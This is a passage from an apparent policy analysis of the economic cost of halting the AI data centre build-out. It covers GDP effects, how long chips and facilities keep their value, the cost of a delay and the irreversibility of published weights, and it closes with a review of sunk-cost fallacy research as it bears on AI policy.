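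Shares of growth are also unstable. Bove traces Sacks's 75 percent to official figures in which computers, software and research added 1.52 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2 percent. Consumer spending added 1.08 points, which by the same method is 54 percent of growth. The two shares add up to 130 percent because other parts of the economy, including imports, reduced growth. The method gives absurd results when total growth is close to zero. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so anything that added one point would have supplied 500 percent of growth.

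The 1.52 points also include software and research that have nothing to do with AI, and they count imported equipment in full. When an American company buys a server for $100 and $90 goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100, but GDP excludes the $90 of imports and rises by only $10. Statisticians raised their estimate of GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 by half a percentage point, to 2.1 percent, mainly because they had overestimated imports, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

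In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) allows for imports when measuring how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction has risen above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75 percent of it goes to imports, so only about 0.3 percent of GDP is American production.

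He then puts the extra spending into the Federal Reserve's forecasting model, which has 284 equations and includes the central bank's response. Because the economy was already near full employment, the extra demand raises interest rates, which reduces other investment such as housing. Furman finds that the build-out alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. Adding the stock market boom brings the figures to 0.6 percent and 0.3 points.

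Other evidence also suggests that AI has partly displaced other activity. Furman calculates that private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that the boom crowds out investment elsewhere by raising the cost of finance. Some of that investment would return if AI companies stopped competing for the same funds, though it would take time.

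None of these estimates includes what AI may add to productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that this effect is small so far. It could become much larger, and stopping would then forfeit future benefits. But this reason to want AI would be just as strong if construction had not yet begun.

### What a reversal would cost

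Furman expects the effects to reverse if the boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which he says is nothing like a recession. He stresses that these estimates come from only one model.

The Economic Policy Institute gets a higher figure from a simpler calculation. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, which were priced at about 40 times company earnings. If prices fell to a more normal 30 times earnings, households would lose about $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock wealth lost, so consumption would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. A loss of housing wealth would reduce spending at least twice as much per dollar, which is one reason the 2008 crash was so damaging.

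AI-related investment categories added 0.76 points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of about 0.4 points from 2007 to 2019. The institute attributes the difference of about 0.35 points to AI. The table compares the two sets of estimates.

| Effect on US GDP | Furman: gain by the third quarter of 2026 | Economic Policy Institute: possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and equipment | 0.3% | 0.35%, before deducting imports |
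| Share prices | 0.3% | 0.65% |
| Together | 0.6% | 1.0% |

In *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, Bivens, the institute's chief economist, calls a 1 percent shock "halfway to recession" because he puts sustainable growth at just under 2 percent. He describes his estimates as aggressive. AI-related companies account for only 50 to 60 percent of the rise in share prices since 2022, and a fall in those prices might take more than a year. But his investment figures end in mid-2025, and companies have spent much more since.

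The economy has also grown faster than he assumed. It grew at annual rates of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). With the first quarter's 2.1 percent, the average is just under 3 percent. Subtracting one point would leave growth of nearly 2 percent, and subtracting Furman's half point would leave about 2.4 percent. *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows* (Pringle, 2025) reported a warning by the consultancy Oxford Economics that predates this acceleration. But if growth fell back before investment slowed, the economy would have less room to absorb the loss.

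The damage from a legal ban could exceed both estimates. Furman models a return to the earlier trend, whereas a ban might stop nearly all data centre spending at once. He puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP. If 75 percent of that is also imported, the direct loss would be about 0.6 percent of GDP instead of 0.3. Neither estimate includes a chain of loan defaults, which is the most likely way for an ordinary downturn to become severe. A recession is therefore possible, especially if the government acts without warning and share prices collapse. A gradual slowdown that let companies finish what they had started would be much less dangerous. A limit on training more capable models would not directly stop construction, because data centres can also run existing models, but it could still lower share prices.

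The government could offset part of the loss. The Economic Policy Institute recommends the usual remedies for a recession, lower interest rates and more support for families on low and moderate incomes. In its view, the housing crash did lasting harm in the 2010s mainly because governments cut spending too soon. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target in late 2026, which would normally discourage rate cuts, but a fall in demand would reduce inflation.

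A downturn could also come without a halt, because investors may lose confidence for reasons unrelated to regulation, as they did when Huang resigned. Nvidia's shares rose 34 percent on the day he returned. Two days later they fell more than 8 percent, to below their price when he left, and the wider market fell more than 2 percent, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen*. Gary Gensler, a former head of the agency that regulates American financial markets, expects AI investment to shrink eventually and is unsure only how bad the recession will be. If he is right, a government halt would add only the harm of making the downturn earlier or sharper.

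Even if a halt caused a recession, that would be one cost to weigh against others. Leaving aside AI's future benefits, a halt that cost one percent of American GDP, a little over $300 billion, would break even if it lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster costing a full year's output. Macroeconomic estimates cannot settle the disagreement between people who oppose a halt because they think the danger is negligible and people who fear extinction and would consider $300 billion a low price.

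The economic cost of stopping the build-out is rising. If it levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, Furman expects its contribution to GDP to grow from 0.3 percent to about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If it keeps expanding by half a percent of GDP a year, the contribution reaches 0.7 percent, and there will probably be more debt too. A government that thinks it may have to stop the build-out therefore has a reason to limit the economy's dependence on it now, for instance by restricting loans to data centres with a single tenant.

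## How hard the compute build-out is to undo

How much a halt would waste depends on what the chips, buildings and power equipment would be worth without frontier training. The build-out can be irreversible in four ways. It is physically irreversible if the equipment can do nothing else, and financially irreversible if its owners cannot get their money back. It is politically irreversible if so many people come to rely on it that no government will restrict it. The spread of knowledge is also irreversible, because developers cannot recall weights they have released or methods they have published.

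Physical and financial irreversibility can differ widely. A chip switched from training models to answering customers' questions works as well as before, but if many other chips are switched at the same time, its owner may lose most of the investment.

### Spent, promised and announced

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In October they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. The market researcher Dell'Oro expects worldwide spending on data centres to pass $1 trillion in 2026, up from just over $700 billion in 2025, CIO Dive reports.

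The companies have promised far more than they have spent. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle have committed about $1.3 trillion to future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Some of this money is for things other than data centres.

Only money already spent is fully sunk. A company may be able to pay to cancel an order, and the developer of an announced project may have paid for little more than a site and a planning application.

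Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the cost of a new AI data centre. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites estimates of 70 and 80 percent. The rest goes to construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators.

### Chips

AI chips rarely wear out. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that had to replace only six of its 1,056 Nvidia chips, a rate of less than 1 percent a year. Google and Microsoft have kept some chip models in their clouds for seven to nine years and retired them while they still worked.

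Chips lose value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Nvidia's H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, but strong demand had pushed the price back up to $2.35 by March 2026.

These swings determine how much of the investment an owner recovers. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. It therefore paid for itself in about 17 months. At the October 2025 price, the same chip would have earned about $8,000 a year and taken five years to pay for itself.

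Companies now usually assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, whereas three or four used to be common, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. At about the same time, Meta raised its figure to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry thinks that assuming such long lives overstates the industry's profits, but Cooper does not find the assumption unreasonable.

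Even by the longer estimates, a data centre's chips, its largest expense, last no more than about six years. A government that wanted less computing capacity would not have to dismantle anything, because capacity would shrink if owners retired old chips without replacing them.

The build-out has been growing so fast, however, that most chips would still be fairly new if it halted now. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows by half every year, 61 percent of them are no more than two years old. The table extends this arithmetic to a halt in purchases, assuming that every chip costs the same and loses its value evenly over six years.

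| Years after purchases stop | Share of the chips' original cost not yet written off, if the fleet had been growing 50% a year | Same share, if the fleet had not been growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 4 | 11% | 6% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

A sudden halt therefore causes the largest financial loss during rapid growth, but most of the lost value would have depreciated within four years anyway. The table probably overstates the remaining value because it spreads depreciation evenly, although chips earn more when they are new.

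Each replacement is a new decision, but the owner already has the building and its power supply. Refilling the site with chips costs about $75 for every $100 a new site would cost, so an owner may replace chips even when the market is too weak to justify new construction. Some owners have also ordered chips years ahead, so they have in effect already made part of the next decision.

### Buildings and power

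Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that buildings, power systems and cooling last 15 years, compared with four for chips. A data centre is too specialised to make a good office or warehouse, but it can house several generations of chips and many kinds of computing. Its owner therefore needs some demand for computing, but not necessarily for frontier training.

Power equipment has more uses. A gas turbine or a solar farm built for a data centre can supply a factory or a town if one is close enough or the grid can carry the electricity. Such equipment is also scarce. Buyers of large transformers in North America wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five. A data centre that gave up its transformers might find buyers, but manufacturers build large transformers to order, and another site might need a different design.

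The shortage also makes it hard to reverse a cancellation. In the United States, the typical large power project of 2024 waited 30 months for approval to join the grid and another 35 to begin operating. A developer that abandons a site with a secure power supply may have to wait years for another, so it has a reason to keep the site even when it doubts it will build. Keeping the site preserves the option to build without committing the $75 that would go into equipment.

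### Leases, orders and debt

Contracts can make a company's position look more flexible than it is. Meta plans to lease Hyperion, a giant data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion and the right to extend the lease to 20 years. But *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports, citing a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, that Meta has also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it does not stay for the full 20 years. Meta can still leave early, but doing so could be very expensive.

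Funds managed by Blue Owl own most of Hyperion, and the joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds, as 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026) explains. If Meta left, the guarantee would determine how Meta and the bondholders split the loss, but not the size of the loss to society, which depends on what else the building could be used for.

The $3 trillion in commitments is a poor measure of what society would lose by stopping. If a company cancels an order for chips that have not yet been made, it may pay a penalty, but the factory can make something else. The commitments are a better guide to how hard the companies would fight a halt.

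Debt likewise spreads the loss to more people without making the equipment any less useful. Five large American technology companies had about $1.35 trillion in reported debts and $1.65 trillion in further obligations off their balance sheets, according to Nikkei figures in Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. Lenders also seem to think chips are short-lived. Zeoli reports that they require borrowers to repay loans secured on chips within three to five years, before the customer's contract for the chips ends. Bonds that finance buildings can last much longer, so their holders are relying on somebody to keep installing new equipment in them.

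### Whether the hardware could serve existing models

The main reason to expect the assets to survive a pause is that chips used for training can also run finished models. The Carnegie study assumes that a data centre normally trains new models while its chips are new and later runs finished models for customers. A pause in frontier training would make this switch happen earlier.

Demand for old chips has held up so far. Nvidia's A100, which Amazon first rented out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, so the owner earns more by keeping it on than by shutting it off. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029. Google's head of AI infrastructure has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips are fully used.

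All of this happened during a boom, when customers wanted more computing than they could get. Under a pause, every frontier developer would have spare training chips at the same time, so the chips, like Pindyck's steel mill, could lose their resale value just when their owners wanted to sell.

Suppose that frontier training uses half of all AI chips, and that a pause shifts those chips to serving customers. If customers spend the same total as before, the doubled supply halves the price of an H100 from $2.35 an hour to about $1.18. Running the chip costs $0.40 an hour, so its owner would keep it on and earn a margin of $0.78 an hour, 60 percent less than before. If the price fell by three quarters, to $0.59, the owner would still keep the chip on, but the margin would be a tenth of what it was before the pause. The owner would turn the chip off only if the price fell below $0.40.

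In this example the hardware remains useful long after the investment has failed. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) similarly argues that in today's market, old chips that still work do not necessarily earn enough to justify their cost.

A second difficulty is that investors are paying for future demand, much of which may depend on better models. In the Carnegie model, a 5 percent rise in a data centre's steady revenue raises its value by about 8.5 percent. If a fall in revenue has an equal and opposite effect, a lasting drop of just over 3 percent would cost the owner as much as opening a year late. Data centres planned around rapid progress could lose far more than that if progress slowed, even if customers kept using existing models.

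Some companies would also find the switch harder than others. Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders, according to Rajgopal, so it would have to use its spare chips in its own products or start a new business. Scientific computing could take some of the surplus, but probably not much. Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, ran 27,756 older Nvidia chips for five and a half years. By December 2025, a single OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 much more powerful ones.

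Other effects would support prices. If companies expected a long pause, they would order fewer new chips, and the old ones would become obsolete more slowly. Cheaper computing would also attract customers who cannot afford it now. Nobody has measured the net effect, but the evidence suggests that a pause in training would leave most of the hardware in use and many of its owners with losses. A ban on operating large data centres, by contrast, would strand the chips as well.

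### What a year's delay costs the owner

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They estimated its construction costs, running costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years, added the value of the business at the end of that period, and discounted everything to the present at about 6 percent a year. The data centre in the United States would be worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose from various setbacks.

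| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |

A year's delay costs more than 5 percent of the data centre's value. Most of this loss comes from discounting. At a discount rate of 6 percent, receiving $10 billion one year late reduces its present value by about $570 million. The owner still earns the profits and pays for the chips, but later.

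This loss explains why companies are in such a hurry. An owner would do better to pay double for electricity than to open a year late. The loss also gives a rough test of when a company should wait for more information. Suppose that by waiting a year, a company might learn that its data centre would lose $5 billion, in time to cancel it. By the same discounting, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of such news were above roughly 12 percent. A company may reasonably think the chance is lower, especially since it does not count harm to anyone else.

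The same result is less discouraging for a government, because a data centre that opens a year late keeps almost 95 percent of its private value. But the model leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which a government would also have to count. It also leaves out any advantage an AI developer gains over its rivals by having more computing power sooner, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider critical.

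The estimate depends on its assumptions about revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who call their conclusions tentative, assume that the newest chips rent for $10 an hour and are in use 70 percent of the time. If the data centre were worth half as much, a delay would cost about half as much.

The Carnegie figure applies to a delay that begins before the chips arrive, since chips usually come at the end of construction. A data centre that had to shut down for a year just after reaching full capacity would forgo almost $2.4 billion in revenue. It could not simply earn that money later, because its chips would be competing with newer ones. Restrictions on new data centres are therefore much cheaper if they take effect before the owner installs the equipment. The Carnegie figure also does not estimate the cost of a pause on frontier training alone, because the data centre could still open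 on time and serve existing models.

### Cancelled projects and political commitment

Developers sometimes abandon data centre projects. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to figures from the monitoring project Data Center Watch that Fortune (2026) reported in May. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and more than 20 followed in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by a later count, developers had delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in that quarter.

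These sums are the announced value of whole projects, many of which may still go ahead, so they do not measure how much money anyone lost or saved. But they suggest that announcing a project commits a developer to very little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders' reports that two thirds of data centres' requests for power are dropped when developers are asked to pay.

There is disagreement about how much of the build-out is this tentative. The research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres, needing 16 gigawatts of power, that developers planned to complete in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months.

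SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks individual sites, dismisses such claims. Over six months, its forecast of what the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for data centres that other firms build and rent out moved by less than 5 percent. Both accounts can be partly right if many of the projects that slip are speculative ones that a good forecaster never counted on. In that case, cancellations are good evidence that distant plans can still be changed, but poor evidence that the largest companies would readily drop what they have started.

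Cancellations also suggest that the build-out can still be reversed politically. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the following months. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it.

Governments can make the build-out harder to reverse by promising long-term tax breaks. India has offered a 20-year tax holiday to foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour building quickly in democratic countries, but they think it unwise to lock in tax breaks for decades while AI may be changing the economy. They assume each generation of chips lasts four years, so India's tax holiday would span about five generations.

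### Knowledge outlasts the hardware

Chips lose most of their value within a few years, but the models trained on them can last indefinitely. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can still use the model after the data centre used to train it shuts down. A published method for training models more efficiently is equally permanent, and it lets developers do more with the chips they have left.

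A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw or delete the model, as long as nobody has stolen a copy. Training a model is therefore less final than publishing its weights, even if a private model takes the same chips and money to train as a published one. A government worried about irreversible harm would learn little from the size of the build-out alone, because a small data centre can produce a model that nobody can recall, while a large one may only serve existing models. A rule that halted construction but let developers keep publishing the weights of ever more capable models would delay construction, which is easier to undo, while still allowing publication, which is permanent.

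## When past spending is a reason and when it is a fallacy

Once owners have paid for chips and data centres, they often have good reason to keep using them, because the equipment still earns more than it costs to run. But people also continue projects for a bad reason, to avoid wasting what they have already spent. In 1981, when the US Congress was considering whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal in the American South, Senator Jeremiah Denton objected that ending "a project in which $1.1 billion has been invested" would mishandle taxpayers' money. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes his remark as an example of the sunk-cost fallacy.

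Outsiders can find it hard to tell good reasons for continuing from bad ones. The evidence that people commit the sunk cost fallacy is also weaker than its fame suggests.

### The early experiments

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked 240 business students to imagine managing the finances of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for product development, and the others read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other. They then divided a further $20 million between the two.

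Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the average for the chosen division was between $8 million and $10 million. This became the standard example of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after learning that it is failing. Staw attributed this to people wanting to justify their own earlier decisions. Students who had inherited a failing division faced the same prospects but had no decision of their own to justify. Someone had already spent the first $10 million in every version, so the experiment measured the effect of feeling responsible for the earlier decision, not the effect of past spending.

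In one questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, which turned out to be on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, and they could not return or resell either ticket. The prices should therefore have made no difference, but 33 of 61 people chose the $100 trip.

Another experiment used real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer counted how many tickets each person used, leaving out six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

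The famous theatre study provides weak evidence. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences in the first half of the season passed the usual 5 percent threshold only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

Their third well-known study is the closest to a decision about AI. People imagined they were president of an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last 10 percent of the budget to finish. Other people read that the company had spent nothing so far, that the rival's plane was already on sale, and that an employee had proposed spending $1 million to develop a plane that radar could not detect.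 Only 10 of 60 would have spent the money.

Arkes and Blumer saw a possible flaw in this comparison, because people might have expected a plane that cost $1 million in total to be worse than one that cost $10 million. They therefore repeated the second version with a cost of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But this change also made the future cost ten times the cost of finishing in the first version, which is a good reason to refuse. The ski trips are a cleaner test, as Arkes and Blumer acknowledge.

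They offer two explanations for the effect. One is that people do not want to look wasteful, even to themselves. The other comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so to someone already far behind, losing more matters less than winning the same amount back.

Suppose a gain or loss feels as large as its square root. An investor can pay 4 for a one-in-four chance of receiving 12, which loses 1 on average. Someone with no past losses will refuse, because the gamble feels worth −0.8 and refusing feels worth 0. Someone who has already lost 8, and still measures gains and losses from where they started, will accept. Stopping feels like −2.8. The gamble offers a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a three-in-four chance of being down 12, which feels like −3.5, so on average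 it feels like −2.6.

### How well the findings have held up

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) reviewed research from 1976 to 2013 in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*. They combined 98 measurements of the effect and found clear evidence that it exists. They distinguish between using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and paying more to finish a project, such as the plane. When people decide whether to use something, the effect weakens with time, as it did at the theatre. Older adults are less prone to it than younger ones.

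Knowing economics does not seem to help people much in avoiding the sunk cost fallacy. Roth and colleagues found no reliable benefit from familiarity with economic decisions. Arkes and Blumer had given the ski-trip question to students who had learned about sunk costs earlier that term, and to psychology students with and without any economics. About a third of each group chose the $100 trip.

Roth and colleagues warn that many studies of unfinished projects mix the effect of past spending with other influences. For example, a project on which people have spent a lot is usually also close to completion, and people may like finishing things. Roth and colleagues' estimates for unfinished projects, which matter most for AI policy, therefore include more than the sunk-cost effect.

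Staw's result has been difficult to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran his experiment in Polish with 365 people, 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well, whether or not they had chosen those divisions themselves. Responsibility for the first choice made no detectable difference, even after bad news. Staw had also asked the students who made the first choice to explain it briefly, a step that Białek and colleagues left out. If people escalate to justify themselves, omitting this step might weaken the effect.

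Other replication attempts have been more successful, though only partly. A database of replications lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes on people's reluctance to be wasteful and reproduced the results of two.

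The sunk-cost effect is least reliable when people have something real at stake. In a large field experiment in Zambia described by Roth and colleagues, researchers sold households a water purifier at different prices and found no sign that those who had paid more used it more. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to leave it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias in a two-stage investment task. According to Białek and colleagues, the same participants showed the usual bias when they answered hypothetical questions, but the opposite bias in the task itself. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the behavioural evidence as "limited and inconsistent" compared with the survey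 evidence.

The fallacy is therefore real enough to watch for, especially in what people say. But these experiments are a poor basis for predicting that executives with billions of dollars at stake will behave like students making decisions about an imaginary plane.

### Elected officials

Politicians may be different because they spend other people's money and have to defend their decisions in public. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens of those countries. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians tend more strongly than citizens to escalate commitment when they face sunk costs.

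*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the full wording and results for the following scenario. Five years ago, a government put $500 million into loans for small businesses and expected to get it all back. It has recovered $450 million or $300 million, depending on the version. The department in charge now wants another $100 million to help businesses that are struggling to repay, and forecasts that within a year this will recover the whole shortfall and the new $100 million as well. In half of the versions, an election is a month away and reporters are asking how the politician will vote.

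| Share voting to extend the programme | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 84% | 71% |
| Belgium | 85% | 69% |
| Canada | 75% | 60% |
| Israel | 90% | 84% |
| Shortfall of $50 million | 86% | 72% |
| Shortfall of $200 million | 81% | 70% |

In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), Sheffer and Loewen write that politicians are significantly more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than citizens are. The overall gap is 13 percentage points, which is too large to be chance in a sample of 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens.

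The experiment does not support this interpretation. If the department's forecast is right, spending $100 million returns $150 million when the shortfall is $50 million, and $300 million when it is $200 million. Anyone who believes the forecast should vote for the extension in both cases, even if they ignore the money already lost. The gap between politicians and citizens could arise because politicians trust officials' forecasts more than citizens do.

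The larger shortfall is the better test. People who wanted to recover past spending had four times as much to recover, and the forecast gain was also four times as large, yet support did not increase. It fell slightly in both groups, by amounts that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people trusted the department less when it had lost more. A cleaner test would vary only the past loss, for example by comparing losses of $50 million and $200 million when spending another $100 million would return $150 million in either case.

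Sheffer and colleagues show that politicians are more willing than citizens to keep a disappointing programme going, and hold more strongly to whichever policy is described to them as the status quo. This suggests that legislators who have granted data centres tax breaks or subsidies may be slow to withdraw them, whatever their motive.

### Good reasons that can look like the fallacy

People who continue a project because they have already spent a lot on it can be acting rationally. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that past spending can rationally affect decisions in a broad range of situations. Past spending can provide information, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else.

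Past spending can carry information about how much more a project will need. Suppose a research project will need either 6 billion or 12 billion in total, with equal probability, and will be worth 4.5 billion once it succeeds. After spending 5 billion without success, the developer has an even chance of finishing with one billion more. That chance is worth 2.25 billion, so the developer should spend the extra billion. After spending 7 billion without success, the developer knows that the total is 12 billion and should stop, because the remaining 5 billion is more than the project is worth. Past spending is a legitimate consideration in both decisions, and in this example having spent more is a reason to stop.

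Past spending can also stand in for information that people have lost. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, trace the sunk-cost bias to limited memory. An investor who has forgotten why a project looked promising can infer from a large initial outlay that it looked very promising. Their experiment gives this theory some support. A new minister who inherits a half-built project without records might reason the same way. If the original forecasts are in the files, the minister should read them instead, since the amount spent then adds no information.

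Outsiders often see AI companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars and infer that the executives, who know their own order books, must expect high demand. The spending is legitimate evidence about future demand, but it is weaker evidence if companies are investing mainly because their rivals are.

Reputation can matter because other people predict future behaviour from past behaviour. A government that abandons projects whenever costs rise may have to pay contractors more the next time, and that future cost belongs in the decision. But it matters whose reputation is at stake. If cancelling a project would save the public a billion but lose the minister the next election, only the minister has a reason to continue. If Staw's explanation is right, his students were protecting their own standing in this way.

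Limited money can also make it sensible to finish a project that an investor would otherwise abandon. Suppose an investor started with 12 billion and has spent 8 billion on a project. Finishing it will take another 4 billion and bring in 5 billion, while a different project would cost 10 billion and bring in 14 billion. The investor has only 4 billion left and cannot borrow, so finishing the first project is the best choice available. An investor facing the same choice with 10 billion left should switch. This argument applies to a small company that cannot raise more money, but it is less convincing for governments and the largest technology companies, which can usually borrow.

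IESE, a Spanish business school, describes a further reason to stick with an earlier choice, proposed by the psychologists Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie. People's preferences are sometimes incomplete, meaning they cannot say which of two options they prefer. Once they have picked one, they may reasonably stick with it for consistency and stability. For example, a company that has chosen one of two equally promising chip designs should not reconsider the choice every month. The argument no longer applies once the chosen option is clearly worse.

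### Acting for the sake of the past

In all of these cases, past spending matters only because it affects the future or what people know about it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly goes further in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), arguing that people can have reason to continue because of what they or others have already given. Later events can affect the significance of earlier ones. The years that a campaign's founders devoted to it helped to achieve something if the campaign eventually succeeds, but came to nothing if their successors give up. The successors can therefore still affect whether the founders' work was in vain, and it is not irrational to care about that.

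Arkes and Blumer treat a similar thought as a plain error. They mention people who opposed ending the Vietnam War without victory because doing so would have wasted the lives already lost. On Kelly's view, wanting those deaths to have served a purpose is not in itself a mistake.

One reply is that we should count this wish as a benefit of continuing and weigh it with everything else at stake. It can then justify some further losses, but not unlimited losses. It also counts only if continuing is likely to succeed. Sending more soldiers to a war that the country will lose anyway does not redeem the earlier deaths, and more people die for nothing.

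The argument also depends on what people gave up, and it has some force when they gave their lives or their life's work. Shareholders in AI companies risked their money in the hope of a profit, and it is hard to see why anyone else should accept danger to make that investment meaningful. Engineers who have devoted their careers to the technology have a better claim, but a system that harms people would do little to honour their work.

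The philosopher Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs as a tool of self-control. People who expect to be too tired to go out can buy theatre tickets in advance, counting on their reluctance to waste the money. This works when the earlier judgement was better than the later one. It would be a bad way to decide about AI, where the later judgement may rest on new evidence of danger.

### A test for the fallacy

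We can test an argument for the sunk cost fallacy by changing the sum already spent while holding the future costs, benefits and risks of every option fixed. If the conclusion changes, the reasoning is fallacious.

Suppose a government has spent 8 billion on a project. Finishing it will cost another 4 billion and bring benefits of 5 billion. If the government stops, it can sell what it has built for 0.5 billion. From this point on, finishing gains 1 billion and stopping gains 0.5 billion, so the government should finish. The table shows how changing these figures affects the decision.

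| Version | Gain from finishing (billions) | Gain from stopping (billions) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 0.5 | Finish |
| Benefits fall to 3 billion | −1 | 0.5 | Stop |
| Running the project adds 1 billion of expected harm | 0 | 0.5 | Stop |
| The site would sell for 1.5 billion | 1 | 1.5 | Stop |

The 8 billion does not appear anywhere in the table. If the government had spent 80 billion, every row would be the same.

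The third row also shows how a company and a government can disagree without either committing the fallacy. If the expected harm of 1 billion falls on other people and the company does not have to pay for it, the company gains 1 billion by finishing and should finish if it considers only its own profits. Society gains nothing from finishing, so the government should prefer the 0.5 billion from stopping. Much of the argument over AI comes from this difference in who bears the harm, and accusing the companies of honouring sunk costs does not address it.

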